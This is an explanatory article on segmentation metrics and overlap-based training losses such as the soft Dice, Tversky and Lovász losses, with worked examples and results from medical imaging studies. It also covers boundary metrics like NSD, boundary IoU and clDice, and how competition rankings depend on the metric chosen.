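A benchmark from DLR, the German aerospace centre, reports an instance-weighted IoU for vehicles and other traffic participants alongside the ordinary IoU. This version multiplies each true positive and false negative pixel by the average object size in its class divided by the size of the pixel's own object. If the average car covers 5,000 pixels, each pixel of a 500-pixel car counts ten times, so a distant car has as much influence as a near one. False positives keep a weight of one, because a mask that gives only the class of each pixel does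 not show which car a false pixel belongs to.

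## Training losses built from overlap scores, 2016 to 2026

By 2015, benchmarks scored masks by overlap, but most researchers still trained networks with cross-entropy, which, like pixel accuracy, treats each pixel as a separate case. Bertels, Eelbode and colleagues counted 77 papers at MICCAI 2018, a medical-imaging conference, that trained a segmentation network and judged it by Dice, and 47 of them used a per-pixel loss (*Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation*, 2019).

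### How cross-entropy leads to a blank mask

In the scan of 512 by 512 pixels with a lesion of 1,000 pixels, the lesion fills 0.38% of the image. Suppose an untrained network gives every pixel a probability of 0.5. Training moves each pixel's logit in proportion to the slope of the loss, which for cross-entropy is the gap between the predicted probability and the truth (0 or 1). These gaps add up to 500 over the 1,000 lesion pixels, where training raises the probability, and to 130,572 over the 261,144 background pixels, where training lowers it. All pixels share the same network weights, so the network first learns to lower the probability everywhere.

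The opposing effects of lesion and background pixels on the predictions balance once the network gives every pixel a probability of 0.38%. By then the average loss has fallen 96%, from 0.693 to 0.025, although the network has not located the lesion. Even if it later gives the lesion pixels a probability of 30%, nearly eighty times the base rate, the mask is still blank at a threshold of 0.5.

*V-Net* (Milletari, Navab and Ahmadi, 2016) describes networks that get stuck predicting mostly background, so they miss the object or find only part of it. Earlier teams had given the object's pixels more weight in the loss. Milletari, Navab and Ahmadi instead trained their network, also called V-Net, on the Dice score.

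### The soft Dice loss

Networks learn by gradient descent, which uses the slope of the loss, or how much the loss changes with a tiny change in each output. Dice and IoU count pixels after thresholding, so their slope is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. Raising a pixel's probability from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the mask and the score unchanged, and the score jumps only when a pixel crosses 0.5.

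The soft Dice loss replaces the counts with sums of probabilities. If p is a pixel's predicted probability and g is 1 for object pixels and 0 for background,

soft Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σpg / (Σp + Σg).

The soft Dice loss uses predicted probabilities instead of 0-or-1 predictions, so an object pixel with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true positive. V-Net used a version with Σp² in place of Σp in the denominator. Both versions equal the ordinary Dice loss when every probability is 0 or 1.

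Milletari and colleagues trained V-Net on 50 magnetic resonance scans of the prostate and tested it on 30 more, whose true outlines were kept secret by the organisers of a contest. The mean Dice score was 0.869 with their new loss and 0.739 with a class-weighted cross-entropy. This difference was much larger than the differences among the leading contest entries, the best of which scored 0.879. But the comparison covers only one network and one organ, and a weighted loss can do better or worse depending on its weights.

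The slope of the soft Dice loss shows what replaced those weights. Write I for Σpg and U for Σp + Σg, so that the soft Dice score D is 2I/U. Raising one pixel's probability by a tiny amount adds g times that amount to I and the full amount to U. By the quotient rule, the slope of D is

2(gU − I) / U²,

which is 2(U − I)/U² for every object pixel and −2I/U² for every background pixel. An object pixel therefore pulls (U − I)/I times as strongly as a background pixel, and because U/I = 2/D, this ratio is 2/D − 1.

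| Soft Dice score so far | Pull of an object pixel relative to a background pixel |
|---|---|
| 0.0076 (every pixel of the scan at 0.5) | 263 |
| 0.10 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

At the start of training, the 1,000 lesion pixels together contribute about as much to the gradient as the 261,144 background pixels. The extra weight on the lesion shrinks as the overlap improves.

The same slope shows which uncertain pixels end up in the mask. If a share q of a group of similar pixels belongs to the object, their average slope is 2(qU − I)/U², which is positive when q exceeds I/U, or D/2. Training on soft Dice therefore raises the predicted probability for pixels whose true chance of being object is more than half the current score, the same cutoff that maximises F1.

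### Generalised Dice, Tversky and Lovász losses

With several classes, one can compute the soft Dice loss for each class and average the results. Carole Sudre and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2017, the generalised Dice loss, which adds up the overlaps of all classes first and gives each class k a weight:

generalised Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ w I / Σ w U, summed over classes, with w = 1 / (number of pixels in the class)².

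Without weights, a liver of 100,000 pixels would count a hundred times as much as a gallbladder of 1,000 pixels. Weighting each organ by the inverse of its squared size reverses this ratio, so a network that found all of the gallbladder but missed half the liver would have a loss of only about 0.0025.

The Tversky loss, which Seyed Sadegh Mohseni Salehi and colleagues introduced for segmentation in 2017, gives false positives and false negatives separate weights:

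Tversky loss = 1 − Σpg / [Σpg + α Σp(1 − g) + β Σ(1 − p)g].

The Tversky loss, which weights false positives by α and false negatives by β, is the soft Dice loss when α = β = 0.5 and a soft IoU loss when α = β = 1. Setting α to 0.2 and β to 0.8 gives a soft version of van Rijsbergen's F2, which favours recall. A lesion mask with 800 true positives, 700 false positives and 200 false negatives has a Dice score of 0.64. Its Tversky score is 0.70 with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, and 0.59 with the weights swapped.

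Maxim Berman and colleagues published the Lovász-softmax loss in 2018. It extends the IoU loss, 1 − IoU, from yes-or-no masks to probabilities by a different route:

1. Calculate each pixel's error, which is 1 − p for object pixels and p for background pixels.
2. Sort the pixels from the largest error to the smallest.
3. Start from a perfect mask, make the pixels wrong one at a time in that order, and note how much the IoU loss rises at each step.
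4. Multiply each error by its rise and add up the products.

Suppose a model gives the two object pixels in a four-pixel image object probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, and the two background pixels 0.3 and 0.1. The errors, sorted from largest to smallest, are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Counting the pixels as wrong one at a time in that order raises the IoU loss by 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 and 0. The Lovász loss multiplies each error by its rise and adds the results, giving 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.38. Unlike the soft Dice loss, it is convex in the pixel errors, so it has no false minima when treated as a function of those errors alone. *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues, 2020) explains that this construction requires submodularity, a mathematical property that the IoU loss has and the Dice loss lacks.

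### Adding cross-entropy

Training changes a pixel's probability p through its logit, which multiplies the gradient of the Dice loss by p(1 − p). For a lesion pixel with p = 0.001, that factor is about 0.001, so the Dice loss hardly changes the prediction for a lesion that the network confidently misses. For the same pixel, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is 99.9% of its maximum size.

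Many researchers therefore add the two:

combined loss = soft Dice loss + cross-entropy.

*Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation Using Pre-RT MRI Scans and Cascaded DualUNet* uses this sum with equal weights. Kervadec and de Bruijne (2023), in *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it*, note that it is also the default in nnU-Net, a framework that configures itself for each medical data set and often ranks high in contests. *LUCF-Net* (2024) explains that the two losses are usually paired because Dice training fluctuates widely, and it replaces the Dice part with the Lovász loss.

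### Matching the loss to the metric

Bertels and colleagues start from the principle that a network should be trained to minimise the same quantity used to test it. They show that, on the same mask, IoU is never higher than Dice and never lower than half of it, so a network that does well on either loss cannot do badly on the other.

They prove that no such limit holds between Dice and pixel accuracy, however the two classes are weighted. Suppose an object fills 100 pixels of a million, and a mask covers all 100 along with 10,000 background pixels. The weighted accuracy is about 99% or higher for any weights, but Dice is 0.02. As the object shrinks, the gap between weighted accuracy and Dice can come arbitrarily close to 1. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute for pixel accuracy, so they conclude that training on it gives no guarantee about Dice.

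The proof concerns the worst possible masks, which a trained network may never produce. Eelbode and colleagues therefore tested the losses on six medical tasks with between 43 and 1,166 images each. They trained every network on cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then continued training with one of the losses, and scored the results by five-fold cross-validation.

| Mean Dice score | Cross-entropy | Class-weighted cross-entropy | Soft Dice | Soft IoU | Lovász |
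|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.870 | 0.868 | 0.871 |
| Stroke damage, after treatment | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.357 |
| Stroke damage, acute | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.528 | 0.508 |
| Molar | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Bowel polyp | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.656 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| White-matter lesions | 0.672 | 0.492 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.700 |

The three overlap losses beat both kinds of cross-entropy on every task except the molars, where plain cross-entropy did equally well. The overlap losses did not differ significantly from one another. With the Tversky loss, no other split of the weights was significantly better than 0.5 and 0.5, and on the white-matter lesions a split of 0.1 and 0.9 lowered Dice from 0.712 to 0.581. Cross-entropy often gave better pixel accuracy, however.

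Class imbalance does not explain the whole gain from the Dice loss. Eelbode and colleagues retrained the polyp network while counting only the pixels inside a rectangle around each polyp, and varied the rectangle's size so that polyps filled from 5% to 50% of the counted area. The Dice loss was still significantly better at 50%, where the classes were balanced.

The decision threshold probably explains much of the advantage of overlap losses over cross-entropy. Eelbode and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to produce the masks, and at that threshold the cross-entropy networks systematically marked too little. The best threshold for Dice is about half the highest achievable score, or 0.47 for the molars and 0.18 for the first stroke task. The gain was negligible on the molars, where 0.5 is nearly right, and largest on that stroke task, where 0.5 is far too high. Tuning the threshold for cross-entropy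 would show how much of the advantage remains.

The weighted cross-entropy was also a weak baseline. Eelbode and colleagues set its weights to balance the two classes. For the white-matter lesions, this made each lesion pixel count about 190 times as much as a background pixel. With these weights, the network should mark every pixel that has more than about a 0.5% chance of being lesion, but the best cutoff for a Dice score of 0.71 is about 36%.

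### Twenty losses on four tasks

*Loss odyssey in medical image segmentation* (2021), by Jun Ma, Jianan Chen and colleagues, compares 20 losses on four 3D segmentation tasks, using six public data sets from more than ten medical centres. These figures come from the abstract, as reprinted in the University of Toronto's *New Publication from Dr. Anne Martel* (2021). The losses include variants of cross-entropy and of Dice, two based on the distance between outlines, and sums of these. No loss was consistently best, but sums that include Dice were the most robust.

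According to a Chinese-language summary of the paper, *【文献阅读】医学图像分割中的loss函数选择*, training lasted up to 1,000 rounds of 250 batches, and a third of the samples in each batch had to contain part of the object. This oversampling reduces the imbalance, so plain cross-entropy may perform worse without it than it did in the study.

- The liver is large, and 17 of the 20 losses reached a Dice score above 0.90. Two losses designed for severe imbalance did worst because they marked too much.
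- Liver tumours are small. Dice combined with an outline-distance loss scored highest, with the plain Dice and Tversky losses close behind. Focal loss and class-weighted cross-entropy did poorly. Under most losses, individual scores clustered near 0.8 and near 0.1, so a network tended either to find a tumour or to miss nearly all of it.
- On a set of eight abdominal organs of very different sizes, Dice with cross-entropy was among the best and the generalised Dice loss was the worst. Its heavy weight on the smallest organs may be the reason.

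The comparison also included four versions of the plain Dice loss, with or without squared terms and computed per scan or per batch. The version without squares did best on average, though others were slightly better on individual tasks.

One of the sums that did well pairs Dice with TopK loss, which averages cross-entropy over only the worst-predicted pixels. According to the code page, *Loss functions for image segmentation*, the winner and runner-up of a 2020 contest on brain aneurysms both used it. The choice between such sums affects scores less than the data does. For an entry to the same contest, Ma (2020) trained five networks with each of two sums, each network on a different part of the data. Dice with cross-entropy scored between 0.437 and 0.617 and averaged 0.511, while Dice with TopK averaged 0.519 but scored lower on three of the five parts.

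### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from side experiments in papers that propose a new network. *CASR-Net* (2025) outlines coronary arteries on X-rays, *MAE-SAM2* (2025) finds leaking blood vessels in the retina, and *DGFI-Net* and *SECT-Net* segment brain and liver tumours.

| Dice score after training on | Cross-entropy | Dice loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CASR-Net* | 0.704 | 0.757 | 0.700 |
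| *MAE-SAM2* | 0.538 | 0.544 | 0.559 |
| *DGFI-Net* | 0.803 | 0.840 | not reported |
| *SECT-Net* | 0.838 | 0.845 | not reported |

The Dice loss beat cross-entropy in all four comparisons, by between 0.006 and 0.053. Two papers also tried the sum of the two losses, which was best in *MAE-SAM2* and worst in the other paper. *MAE-SAM2* tuned the weights to 0.9 for Dice and 0.1 for cross-entropy. In *CASR-Net*, the network trained with cross-entropy had 89% recall and 58% precision, while the one trained with the Dice loss had 78% recall and 73% precision. A higher threshold for the cross-entropy network might therefore have closed part of the gap.

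The IoU and Tversky losses failed in *DGFI-Net*, with Dice scores of 0.38 and 0.42, but they did as well as the Dice loss in tests by Eelbode and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the networks in Eelbode and colleagues' tests were first trained with cross-entropy. IoU and Dice rank masks for a single image identically, so such a large gap must come from how the training went.

Better-controlled studies find smaller differences between losses. *Adaptive Tversky Loss for Improved and Generalizable Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared several losses on abdominal organs. With one network, the mean IoU was 58.1% for plain Dice loss, 57.3% when a boundary loss was added and 57.2% for an adaptive focal Tversky loss, and the standard deviations were 6 to 8 points. The survey *A Comprehensive Study on Medical Image Segmentation using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers it impossible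 to name a best loss, and suggests Dice or generalised Dice for mild imbalance and sums of losses for severe imbalance.

The choice of loss can matter more when lesions are hard to find. *CRIL-U-Net* (2026) studied 85 patients with focal cortical dysplasia, a brain malformation that can cause epilepsy. A standard network trained on Dice plus cross-entropy missed 61 of the 85 lesions completely and had a mean Dice score of 0.085. With an alternative loss, which the paper abbreviates as FTF, it missed 49 and scored 0.136. Among the lesions found with each loss, the scores were almost the same (0.302 and 0.320), so the gain came from finding 12 more lesions.

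### Scans with no target, and tiny targets

Networks for 3D scans usually train on small blocks of the scan, called patches, and many patches contain no lesion. In those patches the overlap is zero whatever the network predicts, so the soft Dice loss is 1 with a slope of zero and does not penalize false positives. The exception is when the predicted probabilities are also all zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

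The usual remedy is to add a small number ε, often 0.00001, to the top and bottom of the fraction:

soft Dice loss = 1 − (2Σpg + ε) / (Σp + Σg + ε).

A blank prediction on an empty patch now has a loss of 0, but ε is so small that almost no other prediction gets close to that. In an empty patch of 100,000 voxels (3D pixels), the loss falls to 0.5 only when the probabilities add up to 0.00001, an average of one in ten billion per voxel. Training therefore keeps pushing the network's probabilities on empty patches extremely close to 0.

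*Learning to Look Closer* (2025) reports that training on cerebral microbleeds, tiny spots of old bleeding in the brain, was unstable with the default ε, and that setting ε to 0 avoided this. *UnionCE* (2026) also sets ε to 0 in all its Dice terms. The pull towards certainty on empty patches may cause the instability, though neither paper tests this. With ε at 0, the Dice part ignores empty patches and the cross-entropy part still penalises false positives in them, so the fix depends on using both.

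Other remedies change which patches go into each calculation. Developers can require a share of each batch to contain the object, as the 2021 comparison did. They can also compute one Dice score for the whole batch, so that an empty patch shares a denominator with patches that have lesions and its false positives lower the score. *UnionCE* repeated each microbleed experiment three times and averaged the results, because a single run is unreliable when only 50 of the scans contain lesions.

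### Predicted size and overconfidence

Doctors often need to know a lesion's volume, but even experts can be unsure where its edge is. Suppose 100 pixels certainly belong to a lesion and each of 900 surrounding pixels has a 30% chance of belonging to it. The lesion's expected size is then 370 pixels.

| Probability given to the 900 uncertain pixels | Soft Dice score | Sum of all probabilities |
|---|---|---|
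| 0 | 0.43 | 100 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.49 | 370 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1,000 |

In an image with 100 pixels that are certainly lesion and 900 that each have a 30% chance of being lesion, the soft Dice loss is lowest when the network gives all 900 a probability of 1. The predicted lesion is then 1,000 pixels, 2.7 times the expected 370. If the chance were 20%, the best output would be 0, and the predicted lesion would be 100 pixels instead of 280. The soft Dice loss is therefore not a proper score, because it is not lowest at the true probabilities. V-Net's squared version is less extreme but still wrong, with a best output of about 0.44 for a true chance of 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest at 0.3, and its probabilities add up to the expected 370 pixels.

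In 2021, Jeroen Bertels, David Robben and others reported that training on soft Dice improved the Dice score but could bias the predicted volumes on tasks with high uncertainty. They suggested checking the volumes and recalibrating if necessary.

The same mechanism makes the probabilities overconfident. In experiments by Eelbode and colleagues, networks trained on overlap losses mostly gave probabilities close to 1 within their masks, while networks trained on cross-entropy gave more varied probabilities. Kervadec and de Bruijne plotted calibration for the left ventricle of the heart. With the Dice loss, pixels with a predicted probability of 0.8 were correct about as often as those with 0.1, so a doctor could not use the probabilities to see where an outline is doubtful.

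Alireza Mehrtash and colleagues found in 2020 that averaging the probabilities of several networks trained on the Dice loss improves calibration. Recalibrating on held-out scans is another option, but it cannot distinguish pixels that the network gave the same probability. When the probabilities matter, training on cross-entropy and lowering the threshold avoids the Dice loss's calibration problem.

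### Is the Dice loss a reweighted cross-entropy?

Kervadec and de Bruijne argue that the weights in the Dice loss hardly need to change during training. They replaced the loss with a "mime" that multiplies each object pixel's probability by −1.9 and each background pixel's by 0.1, then sums the results. The weight on an object pixel is always 19 times as large in magnitude as the weight on a background pixel, the same ratio the Dice loss gives at a score of 0.10.

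They tested it on heart scans (20 test patients) and prostate scans (10), using two methods of adjusting the network's weights, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Mean Dice score, % | Cross-entropy | Dice loss | Mime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, Adam | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Heart, SGD | 80.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Prostate, Adam | 87.1 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Prostate, SGD | 84.9 | 84.8 | 84.0 |

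The mime matched the Dice loss to within a point, and its calibration was similarly poor. But the test had little power to find a difference, since the sets were small and the standard deviations were between 4 and 13 points. Both organs are also fairly large, with few uncertain pixels. The mime raises the probability of any pixel with more than a 5% chance of belonging to the object, while the Dice loss at these scores does so only above about 41%. The two rules give similar masks only if few pixels fall between 5% and 41%, and images of stroke damage or tiny lesions may have many such pixels.

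Liu, Dolz and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Label-marginal Biases of Segmentation Losses*, also known as *Do We Really Need Dice?*, compare the two losses by splitting the negative logarithm of the Dice score into two terms. Apart from a constant, it equals

−log(average probability on the object's pixels) + log(predicted share of the image + true share).

The first term is low when the network gives the object high probabilities, much like cross-entropy averaged over the object. The second is low when the predicted region is small, whatever the true size. Cross-entropy also has a size term, but its minimum is at the true proportions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the losses differ mainly in their size bias, and that the bias toward small regions helps with very small objects but hurts on images with objects of all sizes. In the example with 900 uncertain pixels, the first term outweighs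 the second, so the second term's bias does not necessarily make the final mask too small.

To test the idea, they added a term to cross-entropy that penalises the difference between the predicted and true share of each class. The table gives Dice scores for the pancreas and the tumours, and mean IoU for the Cityscapes street scenes, all in percent.

| | Cross-entropy | Dice loss | Both | Cross-entropy + size penalty |
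|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 81.8 | 78.9 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| Pancreatic tumours | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 47.6 |
| Liver tumours | 60.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| Cityscapes, smaller network | 68.5 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Cityscapes, larger network | 72.1 | 59.4 | 71.7 | 73.4 |

The Dice loss improved results on tumours but worsened them on the pancreas and street scenes. With the larger network on Cityscapes, it raised the IoU for traffic lights from 62.6% to 69.0%, but the network scored zero on walls, buses and motorcycles. The size penalty did better than the Dice loss in every row of the results table, although Liu and colleagues had chosen the penalty's strength using test scores from a different dataset, of retinal lesions. On that dataset, adding only Dice's size term to cross-entropy worked about as well as adding the whole Dice loss, which supports their explanation.

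Both papers are right that the Dice loss amounts to a choice of weights, but a cross-entropy with the same weights would produce more useful probabilities. If D is the Dice score the network can reach on an image, weighting object pixels by w = 2/D − 1 gives cross-entropy, at a threshold of 0.5, the same cutoff as the Dice loss. Dividing the predicted odds by w then restores the original probabilities. However, D varies between images, and the weight varies with it, from 1.2 when D is 0.9 to 5.7 when D is 0.3. The Dice loss adjusts this weight for each image or batch, while a weighted cross-entropy usually applies one weight to them all.

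## What overlap scores miss in edges, small objects and rankings, 2018 to 2026

Training on the Dice loss raises the Dice score, but a higher Dice score does not always mean a more useful mask. Dice and IoU depend only on how many pixels are in both the predicted and true masks and how many are in just one of them. Missing a hundred pixels lowers the score by the same amount whether those pixels are a thin rim around a tumour, a section of blood vessel whose loss cuts the vessel in two, or an entire second tumour.

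### The same error at different sizes

Suppose a model draws a square object perfectly but places it one pixel too far to the right. If the square is n pixels wide, the two masks share n(n − 1) pixels, so

Dice = 2n(n − 1) / 2n² = (n − 1) / n.

| Width of the square | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pixels | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 100 pixels | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 pixels | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 4 pixels | 0.75 | 0.60 |

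The error is one pixel in every row, so a mean Dice of 0.75 on tiny lesions may reflect more careful outlines than a mean of 0.95 on livers.

People's outlines show the same effect. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) compared two annotators' outlines of a fridge and of a wing, in photographs where the fridge covered more than 100 times as many pixels as the wing. The outlines differed by a similar distance on both objects, but the IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing. A model can therefore score highly on large objects even if its edges are much rougher than a person's.

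### Distances between outlines

The Hausdorff distance measures the worst disagreement between two outlines. For each point on one outline, one finds the distance to the nearest point on the other, and then repeats this in the opposite direction. The largest of all these distances is the score:

HD(A, B) = max [ largest d(a, B), largest d(b, A) ],

where d(a, B) is the distance from a point a on outline A to the nearest point on outline B. A perfect match scores 0, and there is no upper limit. The shifted square has a Hausdorff distance of 1 pixel at every size.

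One stray pixel can determine the Hausdorff distance. If a model marks a square of 100 by 100 pixels perfectly but also marks a single pixel 50 pixels away from it, Dice is 0.99995 and the Hausdorff distance is 50 pixels. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) points out that one wrong pixel in the reference annotation can have a similar effect.

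Many researchers therefore use HD95, which takes the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the largest. The square's outline has 396 pixels, so with 18 separate stray pixels, about 4% of the predicted outline is wrong and HD95 is 0. With 25 stray pixels, about 6% is wrong and HD95 is 50. An error on less than 5% of the outline can leave HD95 unchanged, even if the error is a missed lesion.

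Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy*, wanted a score for planning radiotherapy. Specialists must outline the healthy organs near a tumour so that the radiation can avoid them, which can take four hours or more per patient. If software draws the outlines first, a specialist still has to correct them, so the team measured how much of the outline would need redrawing. They called the score surface Dice, and it is also known as the normalised surface distance (NSD):

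NSD = (length of A within τ of B + length of B within τ of A) / (length of A + length of B),

where τ is the largest error that needs no correction. An NSD of 0.95 means that about 5% of the outline is too far off.

For example, suppose the organ is a 100 by 100 pixel square and τ is 2 pixels. One mask is 3 pixels too wide on every side. Another is correct except for a bump 40 pixels wide that sticks out 30 pixels.

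| | Too wide on every side | One bump |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hausdorff distance | 4.2 | 30 |
| HD95 | 3.0 | 30 |
| NSD with τ = 2 | 0 | 0.85 |

A specialist would have to redraw the whole outline of the first mask but only one stretch of the second. The first mask has the better Hausdorff distance, which makes sense if a single large error is the main danger.

The NSD depends heavily on τ. If the first mask were 2 pixels too wide instead of 3, its NSD would be 0.98. Nikolov and colleagues set τ separately for each organ, at the 95th percentile of the distances between different specialists' outlines on seven scans. The score therefore penalises only errors larger than nearly all of the disagreements between specialists.

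They tested their network on 24 patients and 21 organs, and compared it with radiographers who had at least four years of experience. For 19 organs, the network's NSD differed from the radiographers' by less than five percentage points. The network did worse on the other two, the brainstem and the right lens.

### Boundary IoU

Cheng and colleagues wanted a score for the edges of everyday objects that also works for small objects. Boundary IoU keeps only the pixels of each mask that lie within d pixels of that mask's own outline, and computes the IoU of the two strips. If a square at least 2d pixels wide is shifted by one pixel, its boundary IoU is (2d − 1) / (2d + 1). With d = 15, that is 0.94 whether the square is 100 or 1,000 pixels wide. A square 10 pixels wide lies entirely within the strip, so after the same shift its boundary IoU equals its ordinary IoU of 0.82.

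To choose d, Cheng and colleagues used objects that two experts had outlined independently. With d at 2% of the image diagonal, about 15 pixels, the median boundary IoU between the experts exceeded 0.9. A much smaller d would penalise differences as small as those between the experts' outlines.

They then scored Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that draws each object's mask on a 28 by 28 grid and enlarges it. They gave it the correct box around each object so that its scores would depend mainly on the masks. The scores are average precision for whole objects, with overlap measured in two ways.

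| Mask R-CNN's average precision | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary IoU | 44.9 | 66.0 |
| With boundary IoU | 44.8 | 25.9 |

Enlarging a coarse grid gives large objects blobby edges, which ordinary IoU hardly penalises. PointRend, which draws finer masks, raised the ordinary score by 4.7 points overall, and the boundary score by 6.0 points overall and 8.5 on large objects.

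Boundary IoU leaves out the interior, so a disc and a ring with the same outer edge can get a perfect score. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend taking the lower of boundary IoU and ordinary IoU. In their experiments, boundary IoU was already lower or equal in 99.9% of cases.

### Centreline Dice for vessels

For blood vessels, roads and nerve fibres, the connections usually matter more than the exact width. *clDice* (Shit, Paetzold and colleagues, 2020) compares two masks of a brain scan that have the same Dice score. One draws the large vessel very accurately but misses the small ones, while the other finds every vessel but gets the width of the large one slightly wrong.

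Their centreline Dice, or clDice, first thins each mask to its skeleton, a line one pixel wide along the middle of each vessel. It then combines two shares:

- topology precision, the share of the predicted skeleton that lies inside the true mask;
- topology sensitivity, the share of the true skeleton that lies inside the predicted mask.

clDice is the harmonic mean of the two, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

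Suppose an image contains one vessel 20 pixels wide and 200 long, and five vessels 2 pixels wide and 100 long. One mask contains only the thick vessel. Another contains all six, but draws the thick one 15 pixels wide.

| | Thick vessel only | All vessels, one too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Topology precision | 1 | 1 |
| Topology sensitivity | 0.29 | 1 |
| clDice | 0.44 | 1 |

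clDice is much less sensitive to a short break. If a vessel 4 pixels wide and 100 long has a gap of 2 pixels, Dice and clDice are both 0.99, although no blood could flow through the vessel as drawn. Shit and colleagues prove that the two masks have the same connections if clDice is exactly 1 for both the vessels and the background, under conditions that vessels and roads usually meet. A score of 0.99 guarantees nothing of the kind. Counting the separate pieces in each mask would reveal this break, because the true vessel is one piece and the predicted vessel is two.

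### Counting objects before measuring them

A doctor who monitors cancer needs to know whether new lesions have appeared. Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 10,000 pixels and two of 100 pixels each. One model outlines the large lesion perfectly and misses the two small ones. Another finds all three but covers only 80% of the large one.

| | Misses two small lesions | Finds all three |
|---|---|---|
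| Dice | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Lesions found | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Panoptic quality | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Alexander Kirillov and colleagues introduced panoptic quality in *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) because pixel accuracy and IoU take no account of which object a pixel belongs to. A predicted object matches a true one if their IoU is above 0.5. The matched pairs are the true positives, and the leftovers are false positives and false negatives. Then

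panoptic quality = (mean IoU of the matched pairs) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN).

The second factor is F1 applied to objects. The first model scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and its single match has an IoU of 1. The second model scores 1, and its matches have a mean IoU of (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.93.

*Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) points out that the score is unstable near the IoU threshold of 0.5. If a model draws a lesion of 4 by 4 pixels one pixel too far to the right, the IoU is 0.60 and the lesion counts as found. If the drawing is also one pixel too low, the IoU is 9/23 = 0.39 and the lesion counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

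### Competition rankings

Researchers often choose a method because it won a public competition. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, examined all 150 biomedical image competitions they could identify up to the end of 2016, which included 549 tasks. The organisers used 97 different metrics and typically gave no reason for their choice. They used Dice in 92% of the segmentation tasks and some form of the Hausdorff distance in 47%.

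The team then recalculated the rankings for 56 segmentation tasks from 2015. In one task, the method that ranked last of ten by Hausdorff distance ranked first by HD95.

The rule for combining results also matters. Suppose two methods get these Dice scores on three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean | Median | Images won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2 |
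| Method B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |

B wins by the mean, but A wins by the median or if the organisers average each method's rank across images. When Maier-Hein and colleagues changed the ranking rule, almost every team changed position in some of the 2015 tasks.

Method A could also win by the mean if it submitted no result for the third image and the organisers ignored missing results. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 82% of all tasks came with no information on how the organisers handled missing results. They estimated that a quarter of the 419 losing entries in the 2015 tasks would have come first if their teams had withheld the worst results.

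To test how much the rankings depended on the choice of images, the team drew 1,000 random samples from each task's test cases, allowing repeats, and ranked the methods again on each sample. The winner remained stable in 21% of the tasks with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95. Competitions had a median of only 20 test cases, so chance had a large effect, especially on scores that depend on a few extreme points. Combining scores with the mean gave more stable rankings than using the median, and averaging scores before ranking the methods gave more stable rankings than ranking them on each case and then averaging the ranks.

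These results favour Dice and the mean for stability, but a stable ranking can still be based on the wrong quality. For example, Dice would consistently rank the model that misses two of three lesions higher.

### Metrics Reloaded

Maier-Hein and Reinke later led an international group that wrote two companion papers on choosing metrics, which Nature Methods published in 2024. Both papers used a Delphi process, in which experts answer a series of surveys and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds until the experts agree.

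The paper on pitfalls drew on 62 experts and suggestions from the public, and lists 37 sources of error. Reinke and colleagues also asked the organisers of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their metrics, and for 24% of the competitions the reason was common practice. Influential later papers also copied a naming mistake from a 2018 contest on cell images, which introduced a "mean average precision" whose "precision" was TP / (TP + FP + FN), Gilbert's ratio from 1884.

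Between 2020 and 2022, 73 experts held five workshops and answered nine surveys to produce the recommendations in *Metrics reloaded*. Each part of the final scheme needed the agreement of more than 75% of them, and at most 7% disagreed with any one part.

A user of the scheme first decides whether the task is to label whole images, find objects, label pixels, or outline each object separately. The user then fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as the size and shape of the objects, whether their edges matter, how reliable the annotations are, and whether some images contain no object. A decision tree leads from these answers to a set of metrics.

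| Property of the problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Objects large compared with a pixel | Dice or IoU together with a boundary measure |
| Annotators place edges imprecisely | NSD as the boundary measure |
| A missed pixel is worse than a false one, or the reverse | Fβ in place of Dice |
| Tube-shaped objects such as vessels | clDice |
| Several separate objects that must all be found | Count objects first, then score the masks of those found |
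| Objects consistently tiny and annotations unreliable | No overlap score |

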